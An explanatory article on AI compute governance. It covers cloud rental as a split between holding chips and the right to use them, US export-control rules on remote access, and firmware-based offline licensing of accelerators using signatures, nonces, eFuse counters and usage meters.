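# Separating custody of AI chips from the right to use them

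## What does it mean to hold a chip without the right to use it?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Anyone who has one installed, with power and cooling, can normally run anything on it. Since about 2023, researchers and officials have worked on ways to change that for the largest uses. One party would keep the hardware, and another would grant, renew or withdraw permission to train frontier models (the most capable of their day) on it. Some of this separation already exists commercially, since several leading AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies. The more ambitious version, which exists only as a design, is a chip that stops or slows down unless an outside authority keeps supplying it with signed permissions.

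### Why control the chips

Nvidia designs most of the accelerators now in use and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study on building usage rules into AI hardware. AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei design competing accelerators.

A single accelerator is nearly useless for frontier training. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, a November 2026 article on a training benchmark, explains that large models often do not fit into the memory of one chip or even one server. Developers therefore spread each model over many chips, which also helps them finish training in days or weeks rather than the months a few machines would take.

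The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) it uses. The research group Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. An Nvidia H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training, so one H100 would take nearly 16,000 years to train Grok 4. A hundred thousand H100s would take 58 days at full speed, or about five months at 40 per cent of it.

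Actual clusters have grown to match. In 2024, Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. According to Hardwareluxx, SpaceX's Colossus 2 now has 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators and 440,000 of the newer GB300.

This appetite for hardware makes computing power, or "compute", attractive to regulators. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, mainly data and algorithms, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

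*Detectable* means that large clusters are hard to hide. In their example, 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Epoch AI now estimates the power and computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centres from satellite images and building permits. But an operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and images from above don't show what the machines inside are doing. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes how clusters are also starting to spread over several sites as they outgrow the power and cooling of one. Spreading out does little to hide the buildings, but it makes it harder to tell which ones are being used for the same model.

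Chips are *excludable*, meaning that the holder of a chip can keep other people from using it. While one user occupies an accelerator, nobody else can have the same computing time. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because once someone publishes them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and removing the original leaves the copies in place. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

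*Quantifiable* is the simplest of the three properties. Inspectors can count chips, and each model of chip has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the duration gives the largest training run possible, but not the size of the run that took place. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules of the EU, the US and the UK and found that all of them relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

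Sastry and colleagues add that very few companies make the chips. When they wrote, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator. A feature added by one or two vendors would therefore reach most of the world's new AI hardware. They also concede that controlling chips becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms reach the same level of performance with fewer operations each year.

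### Custody, authorisation and five roles

*Custody* is physical possession and control of the chips and the building that houses them. *Access authorisation* is permission to run computations on the chips. Custody normally brings access authorisation with it. Anyone who wants to use AI chips must either possess them or rent time from a party that does, and in both cases, as Sastry and colleagues point out, the possessor can shut everyone else out, by pulling a cable if necessary. This excludability is the property that matters most here, because it ties control to possession.

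A custodian of AI chips can use them and can refuse to let others use them. Proposals to separate custody from authorisation would require someone else's consent before the custodian could use the chips. The custodian could still refuse use to others, because outside permission cannot make a custodian switch the machines on.

Ownership is separate from both custody and the right to use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty under which individuals and companies keep ownership of their chips and may go on using them for permitted work, such as running finished models, but must house them in monitored facilities. An owner could therefore have ten thousand accelerators, none of them on its own premises, and lack permission to train anything.

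Five roles recur in these schemes, and the table below uses one site to show how they combine. Nvidia and Oracle announced in October 2026 that OpenAI had trained its model GPT-6 Astra in Abilene, Texas, on a cluster of more than 100,000 Nvidia accelerators in Oracle's cloud. The last column of the table is hypothetical.

| Role | What the party does | Abilene today | Abilene under an outside licence |
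|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian | Has the chips in its possession | Oracle | Oracle |
| User | Chooses the computations and runs them | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Vendor | Designs and sells the chip, signs its firmware | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Issuer | Decides who may use the chips, and for what | Oracle, by contract and control of the network | A regulator or international body |
| Verifier | Checks that the use matches the permission | Oracle, for its own commercial purposes | An independent inspectorate |

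Three companies share the five roles today, and five organisations would share them under the licence. A single company could also hold all five. If Google filled the same halls with accelerators it designed and trained its own models on them, it would be custodian, user and vendor, and by default issuer and verifier too, so nobody outside the company could withhold permission to use the chips.

The split between owner and user at Abilene is not unusual. Epoch AI's table of the largest AI data centres lists the two separately, with SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A map of where chips are located is therefore a poor guide to who trains on them, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same caution about its own location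 data.

### The cryptography that a licence needs

When the issuer and the custodian are strangers or adversaries, the issuer's decision has to reach the chip in a form the custodian cannot forge. A few standard techniques make this possible.

The basic one is the *digital signature*. A party generates two mathematically linked numbers, a *private key*, which it keeps secret, and a *public key*, which it can give to anyone. From a message and the private key it computes a signature:

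signature = Sign(private key, message)

Anyone with the public key can then run a check:

Verify(public key, message, signature) = valid or invalid

The check succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, so changing even one character makes it fail. Computing a valid signature without the private key would take an infeasible amount of work. The signature proves where the message came from and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not hide the message.

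A signature alone doesn't stop a custodian from copying a signed permission and presenting it again next month. A *nonce*, a number used only once, prevents this. The chip generates a new nonce, the issuer signs a permission that contains it, and the chip accepts that permission only once. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) bases its licensing circuits on this exchange.

The chip must also run software that performs these checks correctly. *Firmware* is the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts. The vendor signs each version, and the chip carries the vendor's public key in hardware that the user cannot rewrite. Under *secure boot*, the chip checks the signature before it runs the firmware and refuses any version that fails, so a custodian cannot simply load a version with the licence check removed. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature,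 so some designs also force the chip to use the latest version.

Secure boot protects the chip locally, and *attestation* lets a remote party check which firmware was loaded. As the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of the firmware, then signs the fingerprint with a private key locked in its own hardware. A remote party that checks the signature learns which chip it is dealing with and which firmware is running, without having to trust the computer that the chip is plugged into. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security controls for AI facilities, requires this independence from the host computer for accelerators that handle model weights. The protected hardware that stores the keys and makes the first check is the *root of trust*. If an attacker extracts its private key, no later statement signed in the chip's name can be trusted.

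According to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), iPhones already use such mechanisms to keep out unauthorised applications, and Google uses them to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. These products mostly protect an owner against intruders, whereas a licence scheme would use the same tools against the person holding the chip. Commercial versions are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

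### A control that ends at the point of sale

Export controls gave these tools a political purpose. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Such controls apply to the transaction, so the seller checks the buyer and obtains any required licence before shipping. The controls do little to restrict the chips after they arrive.

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how easily a buyer can exploit this. Exporters screen customers against a government list of banned organisations. A smuggler can set up a shell company in days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. In one reported case, a smuggler founded a company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre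 to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

Officials have no reliable way to learn who holds a chip after export or what it is doing, so their export controls restrict whole countries and product classes, including harmless customers. Ansari found in April 2026 that the controls still depend on checks on use and diversion after the sale, which they do not provide.

In October 2023, a year after the first chip export controls, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), revised them and invited proposals for hardware that could not be used in large numbers to train large models "with capabilities of concern". Chips with such a limit might be exempt from the export restrictions, which gave vendors a commercial reason to take part. In BIS's example, a group of up to perhaps 256 accelerators would communicate at full speed internally,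 but at no more than one gigabyte a second with anything outside the group, in at least one direction. Each device might prove that it belonged to the group with a cryptographic signature, using a private key held in a tamperproof root of trust.

BIS's example uses signatures and protected keys, but nobody issues, renews or withdraws permission after the vendor fixes the limit at the factory. Three reports published within the next four months developed the idea of a continuing permission.

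In *Secure, Governable Chips*, published by CNAS on 8 January 2024, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed putting a security module on every high-end data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current "operating licence", renewed periodically by the manufacturer or a regulator. They estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to secure the hardware. Ten days later, Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, which examined two mechanisms for limiting the use of US-designed chips and the attacks that might defeat them. Its subtitle, reproduced with the abstract in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, repeats the wording of the BIS request almost exactly.

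Sastry and colleagues followed on 14 February with a scheme in which a regulator would renew each chip's licence, the chip producer would administer it, and an expired licence would stop the chip or slow it down. They also suggested a "start switch" that would require several parties to sign before a large training run could begin, modelled on the locks on nuclear weapons. They called all such enforcement "highly speculative" and offered it as a direction for research.

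The licences in these reports cover a chip's work and must be replaced when they run out, whereas an export licence covers one shipment. Because of this difference, the idea spread beyond export policy. By April 2024, Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) described licences from a regulator as a way to prevent unregulated frontier training in general, and proposed delivering a minimal version of the licensing system to existing chips as a firmware update. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, discusses licensing alongside location checks, which owners could use to show that their chips had not gone to a forbidden buyer.

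### Two ways to make the split

In its 2023 notice, BIS asked two adjacent questions, one about limits built into the chip and the other about what rules should apply to customers who develop large models on a cloud provider's machines. These correspond to the two forms that separating custody from authorisation can take.

In the *rental* form, the provider keeps the chips, sells access to them, and can end a user's access by closing their account. This works with existing chips. Sastry and colleagues suggest that regulators set the conditions of access and cloud companies only enforce them, because a company that earns money from every customer has a reason to admit too many.

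In the *licensed* form, the user keeps the chips and an outside issuer permits their use. The issuer cannot unplug the chips and may not know which country they are in. Petrie notes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place. *Offline licensing* avoids the need for this signal. The chip uses up a limited allowance and then slows or stops unless a new licence arrives, so the issuer can revoke permission by withholding it.

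A customer who rents chips has to trust the cloud company with its data and its continued access. An issuer of chip licences has to trust a small piece of hardware held by the party it may want to restrain. Rental uses machines that cloud companies already run. Many licence designs depend on counting operations on the chip, and Ansari concluded in 2026 that this still required research and development.

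## How far does renting compute already make this separation?

A customer who rents AI chips from a cloud company gets an account that lets it run jobs on an agreed number of chips for an agreed time, usually with whatever software it likes. The provider can close the account without special hardware or the customer's cooperation, because the customer has only a connection to the chips.

Rental already separates custody of the chips from authorisation to use them, but no outside party issues that authorisation. Providers decide for commercial reasons whom to admit, and a government that wants to influence those decisions has to impose its own conditions on providers.

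### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued that governments should do this, much as they already use banks against money laundering. Airlines are another of their precedents: they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in cases that the law specifies. Heim and colleagues propose four comparable roles for compute providers:

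- *Securers* protect the models and data on their machines from theft and attack.
- *Record keepers* store high-level information about who used how much compute, so that investigators can later trace a harmful model to a real customer.
- *Verifiers* check who the customers are and whether their reports to a regulator match what the chips did.
- *Enforcers* limit or cut off customers who break the rules, or refuse to run a model whose developer lacks a required licence.

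Enforcement depends on the records and checks, since a provider can't cut off a violator it hasn't noticed. Even without reading customers' code, a provider always has billing data and basic technical data on how they use the hardware. Heim and colleagues judge that this is probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference (running a finished model) and to estimate the compute consumed. For example, if the invoice shows that a customer ran 20,000 H100s for 90 days, and the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the customer performed about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

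A provider can't tell from an invoice what the training data contained or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. To check, it would need access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues suggest that *confidential computing*, in which the hardware shields a customer's data even from the provider, might eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. That needs further research, and so does evasion, because a customer who knows how a provider classifies workloads can try to disguise a training run as something else.

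### The US identity rules that never arrived

The United States had started on part of this system before the paper appeared. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended the duty to foreign resellers of US cloud services. The order also called for providers to report foreign customers who train large AI models (Arnold & Porter, 2024).

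On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a single rule to carry out both orders. It would have required each provider to run a "Customer Identification Program" and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), would have made each provider responsible for its foreign resellers' compliance as well as its own. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that programmes to deter abuse based on good cybersecurity practice would work better than identity checks.

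Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the duty to report AI training. The identity checks kept their legal basis because they rest on Trump's own 2021 order, but *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. A separate proposal of September 2024 would have required AI developers and owners of large clusters to report directly to the government. It also depended on Biden's order, and the Commerce Department had not finalised it by the time Trump revoked the order.

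Congress has since considered a milder measure. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), two House members introduced a Cloud Security Act in June 2026 that would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. This suggests that reporting was not already compulsory.

### Renting around an export control

The same separation weakened export controls. The controls that began in 2022 restricted custody, so a Chinese company could not buy the most advanced chips. But it could rent them in Malaysia, where a local operator kept the hardware, and train the same model with only data crossing the Chinese border.

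BIS's own guidance supported this reading. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice that providing computational capacity was outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In October 2023 BIS forbade exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered chips rented to such an entity. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of advanced AI chips, out of proportion to their economies, as operators there built data centres to serve Chinese customers. Some of the chips were probably also smuggled onward, but renting was easier because it appeared to be legal.

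### The interim rule of November 2026

BIS targeted this trade with an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect immediately, with public comment afterwards. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, when the Federal Register published it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Press reports that give earlier dates refer to BIS's announcement, dated 15 November, or its filing of the text for public inspection on 16 November.

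Press accounts also differ on what the rule covers. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* mentions new licences only for shipments to five countries. The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), contains that requirement and a separate one for data centres that rent to what the table below calls "restricted companies". These have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

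| | Data-centre licence | Five-country licence |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Data centres anywhere outside the US | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand |
| What triggers it | Knowledge that the chips will give restricted companies more than a set amount of compute | Sending advanced chips to the country or transferring them within it, whatever their use |
| Main exemption | Systems used only to recommend products or content, if the supplier reports them | Recipients with a US headquarters or US parent, if the supplier reports monthly |

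The set amount is 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The National Law Review calculates that a data centre crosses the threshold when it gives restricted companies access to 758 H100s or five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems.

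A cluster of 758 H100s is small by current standards. Running for a year at 40 per cent of peak speed, it would perform about 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of the Grok 4 training run. The threshold therefore applies to Chinese customers long before they can train a frontier model on one site.

A chip supplier needs the data-centre licence if it knows, at the time of sale, that the hardware will serve restricted companies above the threshold. BIS expects the supplier to obtain the foreign data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns each customer. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

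The data centre's operator has its own duties. If it buys 2,000 H100s for European customers and a year later rents them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have stayed in the same racks with the same operator. The preamble also covers indirect service, such as when a Singaporean customer trains a model for a Chinese company or merely provides it with one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that operators may have to rewrite contracts to learn about their customers' customers.

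Operators that already provide a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, and applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose, and it is unclear whether an operator must add together the compute it rents to unrelated restricted customers. BIS will review applications case by case.

In effect, BIS has become an issuer for part of the rental market, because it decides whether a Chinese company may use chips in a foreign operator's custody. Chip suppliers and foreign data centres must now carry out the identity checks that the Commerce Department never imposed on American cloud companies. The new licence requirement does not cover American data centres, because chips installed in the United States have not been exported, so a Chinese company that rents a thousand H100s in Texas does not trigger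 it.

BIS also reinterpreted its older rule. It now says the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered chips for a data centre where a restricted company was the buyer or used more than half of the compute remotely. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about these past arrangements contestable.

### Does the Commerce Department have the power?

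The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control the movement of goods, software and technology. The law firm WilmerHale doubts that the act clearly covers computing services, and notes that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had pressed for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed one.

That Act would let the department require a licence for remote access itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). BIS would no longer have to treat a rental contract as a transfer of hardware. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, as did Senator Dave McCormick's version, introduced in December 2025. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

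Congress may also enact some of the same powers through the annual defence bill. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to it. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, contains provisions backed by McCormick against remote access by Chinese AI companies. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one. Any bill that fails to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 has to start again.

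### Chips abroad under an approved operator

A government can also let chips leave the country but restrict who holds them. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, did this by offering the status of *validated end user* to data-centre operators that met its security and reporting conditions. A company headquartered in the United States or a close ally could qualify once and then install chips in most of the world without a licence for each shipment. Such a company could place no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing capacity in any one country outside the group of allies. Companies from elsewhere could seek approval to install chips in a single country, up to a limit.

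The government never enforced the framework. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally did so. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the authorisation for validated data centres among the provisions removed.

The exemption for American recipients still lets a company hold chips without deciding alone who may use them. A US cloud company can bring accelerators to Malaysia without the five-country licence if the supplier files its monthly reports. But the company isn't exempt from the data-centre licence, so it needs BIS's permission before renting more than the threshold to Chinese customers there. Holland & Knight also describes a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates with an exception for preapproved entities, although the rule's own summary names only the other five countries.

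Approval gives the US government leverage over the operator, through the operator's future chip supplies and, if the operator is American, through US law. But the building, the power supply and most of the staff are still in another country. If the host government seized the site, BIS could punish the operator or stop further shipments, but it could not switch off the machines.

### Why rent instead of export?

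Renting out chips leaves the provider's government with more options than selling them does. If a buyer turns out to be a front for a banned company, its chips may already be in another country, whereas a provider that discovers this about a tenant can close the account that day and rent the same chips to someone else. The provider also has usage data, which a chip vendor normally lacks after a sale. Rented access also expires, so a customer cannot stockpile this year's computing time for use after a ban next year, although it keeps any model it has already trained.

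Renting has this advantage only if the provider is willing to act and a government can reach it. A badly supervised operator in a third country offers little of it, and chips rented there may be nearly as useful to a banned company as chips it owns. The case for renting is therefore strongest for data centres in the issuer's own country. However, the November rule does not apply there, and the United States has no customer-identity rule for cloud companies in force.

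Customers object that renting leaves them dependent, since they can lose service through a decision they had no part in. Under the November rule, for example, a Chinese company that signed what looked like a lawful contract in Malaysia may lose its compute in February 2027. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to write rights of audit, suspension and termination into their contracts, so future customers will see the risk stated before they sign.

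Customers in friendly countries have reason to worry too. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight through US providers could make it harder for those companies to sell abroad, especially to foreign public bodies. They suggest industry-led, privacy-preserving standards, which would address the fear of surveillance but not the fear of being cut off.

### Ways around the provider

A customer can divide its work among operators. If a restricted company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, each would be under the threshold and none would have an obvious reason to seek a licence. BIS adds up compute across "linked data centers", but it defines these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That definition fits a single company's campuses better than sites run by ten competitors.

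Splitting the training of one large model across ten operators would slow it down, because the customer would have to exchange data over long-distance links that are far slower than the connections inside a cluster. Splitting is more practical for smaller experiments and for inference. No single operator could detect the splitting, but a regulator might if every operator sent it the kind of usage records that Heim and colleagues propose.

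Shell companies are a cheaper way around the ownership checks. BIS extends these checks to indirect owners to catch companies that restructure or spin off a subsidiary to escape the rule, but the operator still has to rely on what its customers tell it and what it can find in company registers. A smuggler who can set up a company in days to buy chips can use the same company to open a cloud account.

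Sometimes the data-centre operator is itself under suspicion. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. Nvidia has since announced that it will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its location-tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

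The main US leverage over a foreign operator that ignores the rule is control of its future chip supply. Operators that continue without a licence face "future export restrictions", and countries that tolerate evasion could face measures such as import restrictions. Those threats are serious for an operator that wants next year's Nvidia chips, but less so for one that is content with its current stock or can buy from Huawei. Heim and colleagues concede that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight.

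Developers that own their data centres, such as Google, are the hardest case, because the provider and the customer are the same company. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to such firms anyway, so that none could avoid them by calling its use internal. Record keeping can still work, because an inspector can compare a company's logs with its power consumption and the number of its chips. Enforcement is much weaker, because there is no independent provider and the company would have to cut off its own access. A government could still fine the company or send officials to shut down the site.

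## How is a licence issued to a chip and used up?

For developers that own their chips, offline licensing would move enforcement into the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out the steps for a minimal firmware version, which switches the whole chip on or off and does not limit what the custodian runs while it is on.

### From application to halt

To get a licence, the custodian reads the identity numbers of its chips and sends them to the issuer. Petrie suggests that email or a web portal would be enough for this, and that the issuer could also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. If the issuer approves, it signs at least one small file for each chip.

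| Part of the licence | Content | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | The chip that may use the licence | One licence unlocking thousands of chips |
| Licence ID | A number that rises with each new licence | A second use of the same licence |
| Allowance | A number of clock cycles | Unlimited use |
| Signature | Computed from the other parts with the issuer's private key | Forged or altered licences |

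A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. The example licence in Petrie's paper allows 10^15 of them, about a week of continuous use.

The files can reach the chips over a network or on a storage device, so the scheme also works in a data centre with no outside connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which builds Petrie's scheme into a proposed international "pause button" for AI development, allows both.

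Each time a chip starts, secure boot first confirms that it has the vendor's firmware. The firmware then goes through these steps:

1. It searches the chip's permanent memory for a valid licence. The device ID must match the chip, the licence ID must be higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance must be a sensible number (not a negative one, for instance), and the signature must fit the issuer's public key.
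2. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error, requests more licences and does no computing until a valid one arrives.
3. If a licence passes, the chip stores its ID as the highest used so far and then adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The chip works normally while the meter counts down with each clock cycle.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and returns to the first step.

A chip that already holds several licences can move from one to the next without a long interruption. The firmware contains the issuer's public key, and the vendor signs the firmware, so a custodian can't replace the key with its own and write its own licences.

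The meter loses its contents when the power goes off, so a restart wastes whatever remained of the current licence. To preserve the remainder, the chip would need non-volatile memory that it can rewrite but its holder cannot.

### Why not send an "off" signal?

A custodian could block a shutdown command by unplugging a network cable, but under a licence scheme, unplugging it only stops the next licence from arriving. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* calls this arrangement a "deadman's switch", after the handle a train driver must keep holding for the train to move.

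The issuer cannot stop a licensed chip immediately. A chip with four days left on its licence will run for four more days, whatever the issuer decides in the meantime, so users know in advance how long they can work. CNAS distinguished licences from remote shutdown in its December 2024 working paper, which favours research on licences but does not advocate a power to shut chips down remotely at will.

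The drawback is that authorised users' chips also stop if the issuer's servers crash or a link fails for long enough. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends licences that last for days, which leaves time to repair the connection or to carry the messages by satellite or on a storage device. If every copy of the signing key were lost, no chip could ever get another licence, so the paper also recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

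Regular renewal also lets the issuer require current firmware before granting the next licence. The CNAS working paper lists this as a benefit because users would have to install security fixes. CNAS's January 2024 report also proposes using its operating licences to help enforce other rules. A regulator could withhold renewal from an owner that had acquired its chips in breach of an export agreement or refused a legally required check.

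### Preventing a second use

A custodian can copy a licence file, so the chip has to recognise licences it has already used. It can keep a record of used licence IDs, but this works only if the custodian cannot write to the memory that holds the record. With ordinary flash memory, the custodian can copy the memory's contents before loading a licence, use up the licence, and then restore the copy, which erases the record of that use. Signing the record doesn't help, because the old record also has a valid signature.

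Petrie's stronger version keeps the count in *eFuses*, microscopic fuses that a chip can burn but never restore. Chips can use the same kind of memory to record the oldest firmware version they may run. Each new licence burns another fuse, which no copied file can undo. The number of licences is limited because each one uses up a bit, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits.

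The alternative is to generate a fresh nonce for each request, so the chip doesn't need to keep a permanent record of past licences. This defence works only if the nonces don't repeat. *Embedded Off-Switches* uses 128-bit nonces, and even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new one matches an earlier one would be about 1 in 10^25. A faulty or sabotaged random-number generator would make a match far more likely. The paper therefore also describes circuits that build each nonce from a fixed identity number and a permanent counter. The counter would need about 2,000 bits for daily licences over five years.

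Suppose a power cut restarts 100,000 chips in a data centre. If they use eFuse counters and have spare licences in memory, each one loads the next licence and resumes work. If they use nonces instead, each chip has to send a request and wait, and the cluster can't fully restart until the issuer has signed 100,000 new licences. The advantage of nonces is that the custodian cannot stockpile signed licences, because each licence answers a request that the chip has just made.

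Petrie's 2024 paper treated requests with random numbers as a fallback for chips that lack secure memory. *Embedded Off-Switches* (2025) uses such requests as the main method.

### What the meter counts

The allowance has to be in a unit the chip can measure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* adapts a list of candidate units from RAND's 2024 report on licensing. Several track matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in neural networks.

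| What the chip counts | What the count mainly reflects |
|---|---|
| Clock cycles, or energy in joules | How heavily the custodian uses the hardware |
| Uses of the floating-point units | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
| Uses of the integer units | High-speed matrix multiplication |
| Data moved to and from memory | Handling of model weights, intermediate results and training data |
| Data sent between accelerators | Training or inference spread over several chips |
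| Data exchanged over the chip's general-purpose connection (PCIe) | Saving copies of a model, loading training data, distributed training |

Petrie chose clock cycles because every accelerator can count them and they closely track time in use, which is simple to write into a regulation. A chip probably has several clocks, and comparing them could expose tampering. Unlike plain time, cycles also adjust to the chip's speed. If a custodian slows the clock from 1.7 to 1 gigahertz, the example licence lasts 11.6 days instead of 6.8, but the chip does no more work with it.

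CNAS also mentions licences that run for a fixed time. Such a licence would lapse even if the custodian never used it. To enforce the expiry date, though, the chip would need a clock that keeps running without mains power and that the chip's holder cannot set back.

Counting operations comes closest to existing law. As Ansari notes, the EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But a chip can count only its own operations. During the 6.8 days of the example licence, an H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP, and a hundred thousand of them perform about 2.3 × 10^25, more than twice the EU threshold. To apply such a limit to a training run, the issuer would have to know which chips were working together and add up their licences.

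No single count separates training from inference. Both consist largely of matrix multiplication, and both can involve heavy traffic between chips. Recording several quantities at once would distinguish them better. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, it would also make tampering harder and let regulators change the unit if the main inputs to AI development changed.

Much of the measuring hardware already exists. Ansari reports, drawing on the RAND study, that the H100 has counters for power, floating-point operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. A vendor would still have to add logic that compares their readings with the maximum a licence allows. Engineers designed these counters for debugging and left them accessible through firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest choice against a hostile custodian.

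### How long should a licence last?

The length of Petrie's example licence depends on the chip's clock speed. At an assumed 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 × 10^9 cycles a second, the calculation is:

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

A cluster of 100,000 chips running continuously would need about 14,700 licences a day, or one every six seconds. On the same assumptions, a training run the size of Grok 4's would use up about 2.1 million licences. A computer can easily sign that many files. The issuer could approve a whole cluster once and let software sign the renewals.

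The spare memory on the chip is a tighter limit. If each licence burns one bit, the chip's working life is at most the number of spare bits multiplied by the length of a licence. With 100 bits and 6.8-day licences, the limit is about 1.9 years. After that, the chip can't accept another licence under this scheme, even if the issuer wants to renew.

| Spare bits | Working life with 6.8-day licences | Shortest licence for a five-year life |
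|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5 months | 91 days |
| 100 | 1.9 years | 18 days |
| 300 | 5.6 years | 6 days |
| 2,000 | 37 years | 22 hours |

Restarts use up a chip's bits faster, because each one ends the current licence early. A chip that restarts every ten days uses only ten days of each 18-day licence, so its 100 bits last 2.7 years instead of five.

Petrie proposes to deal with the shortage by putting a larger allowance in each licence. A larger allowance also keeps the chip working for longer after the issuer decides to withdraw permission. On a chip with only 20 spare bits, the issuer might have to wait three months for a newly granted licence to run out.

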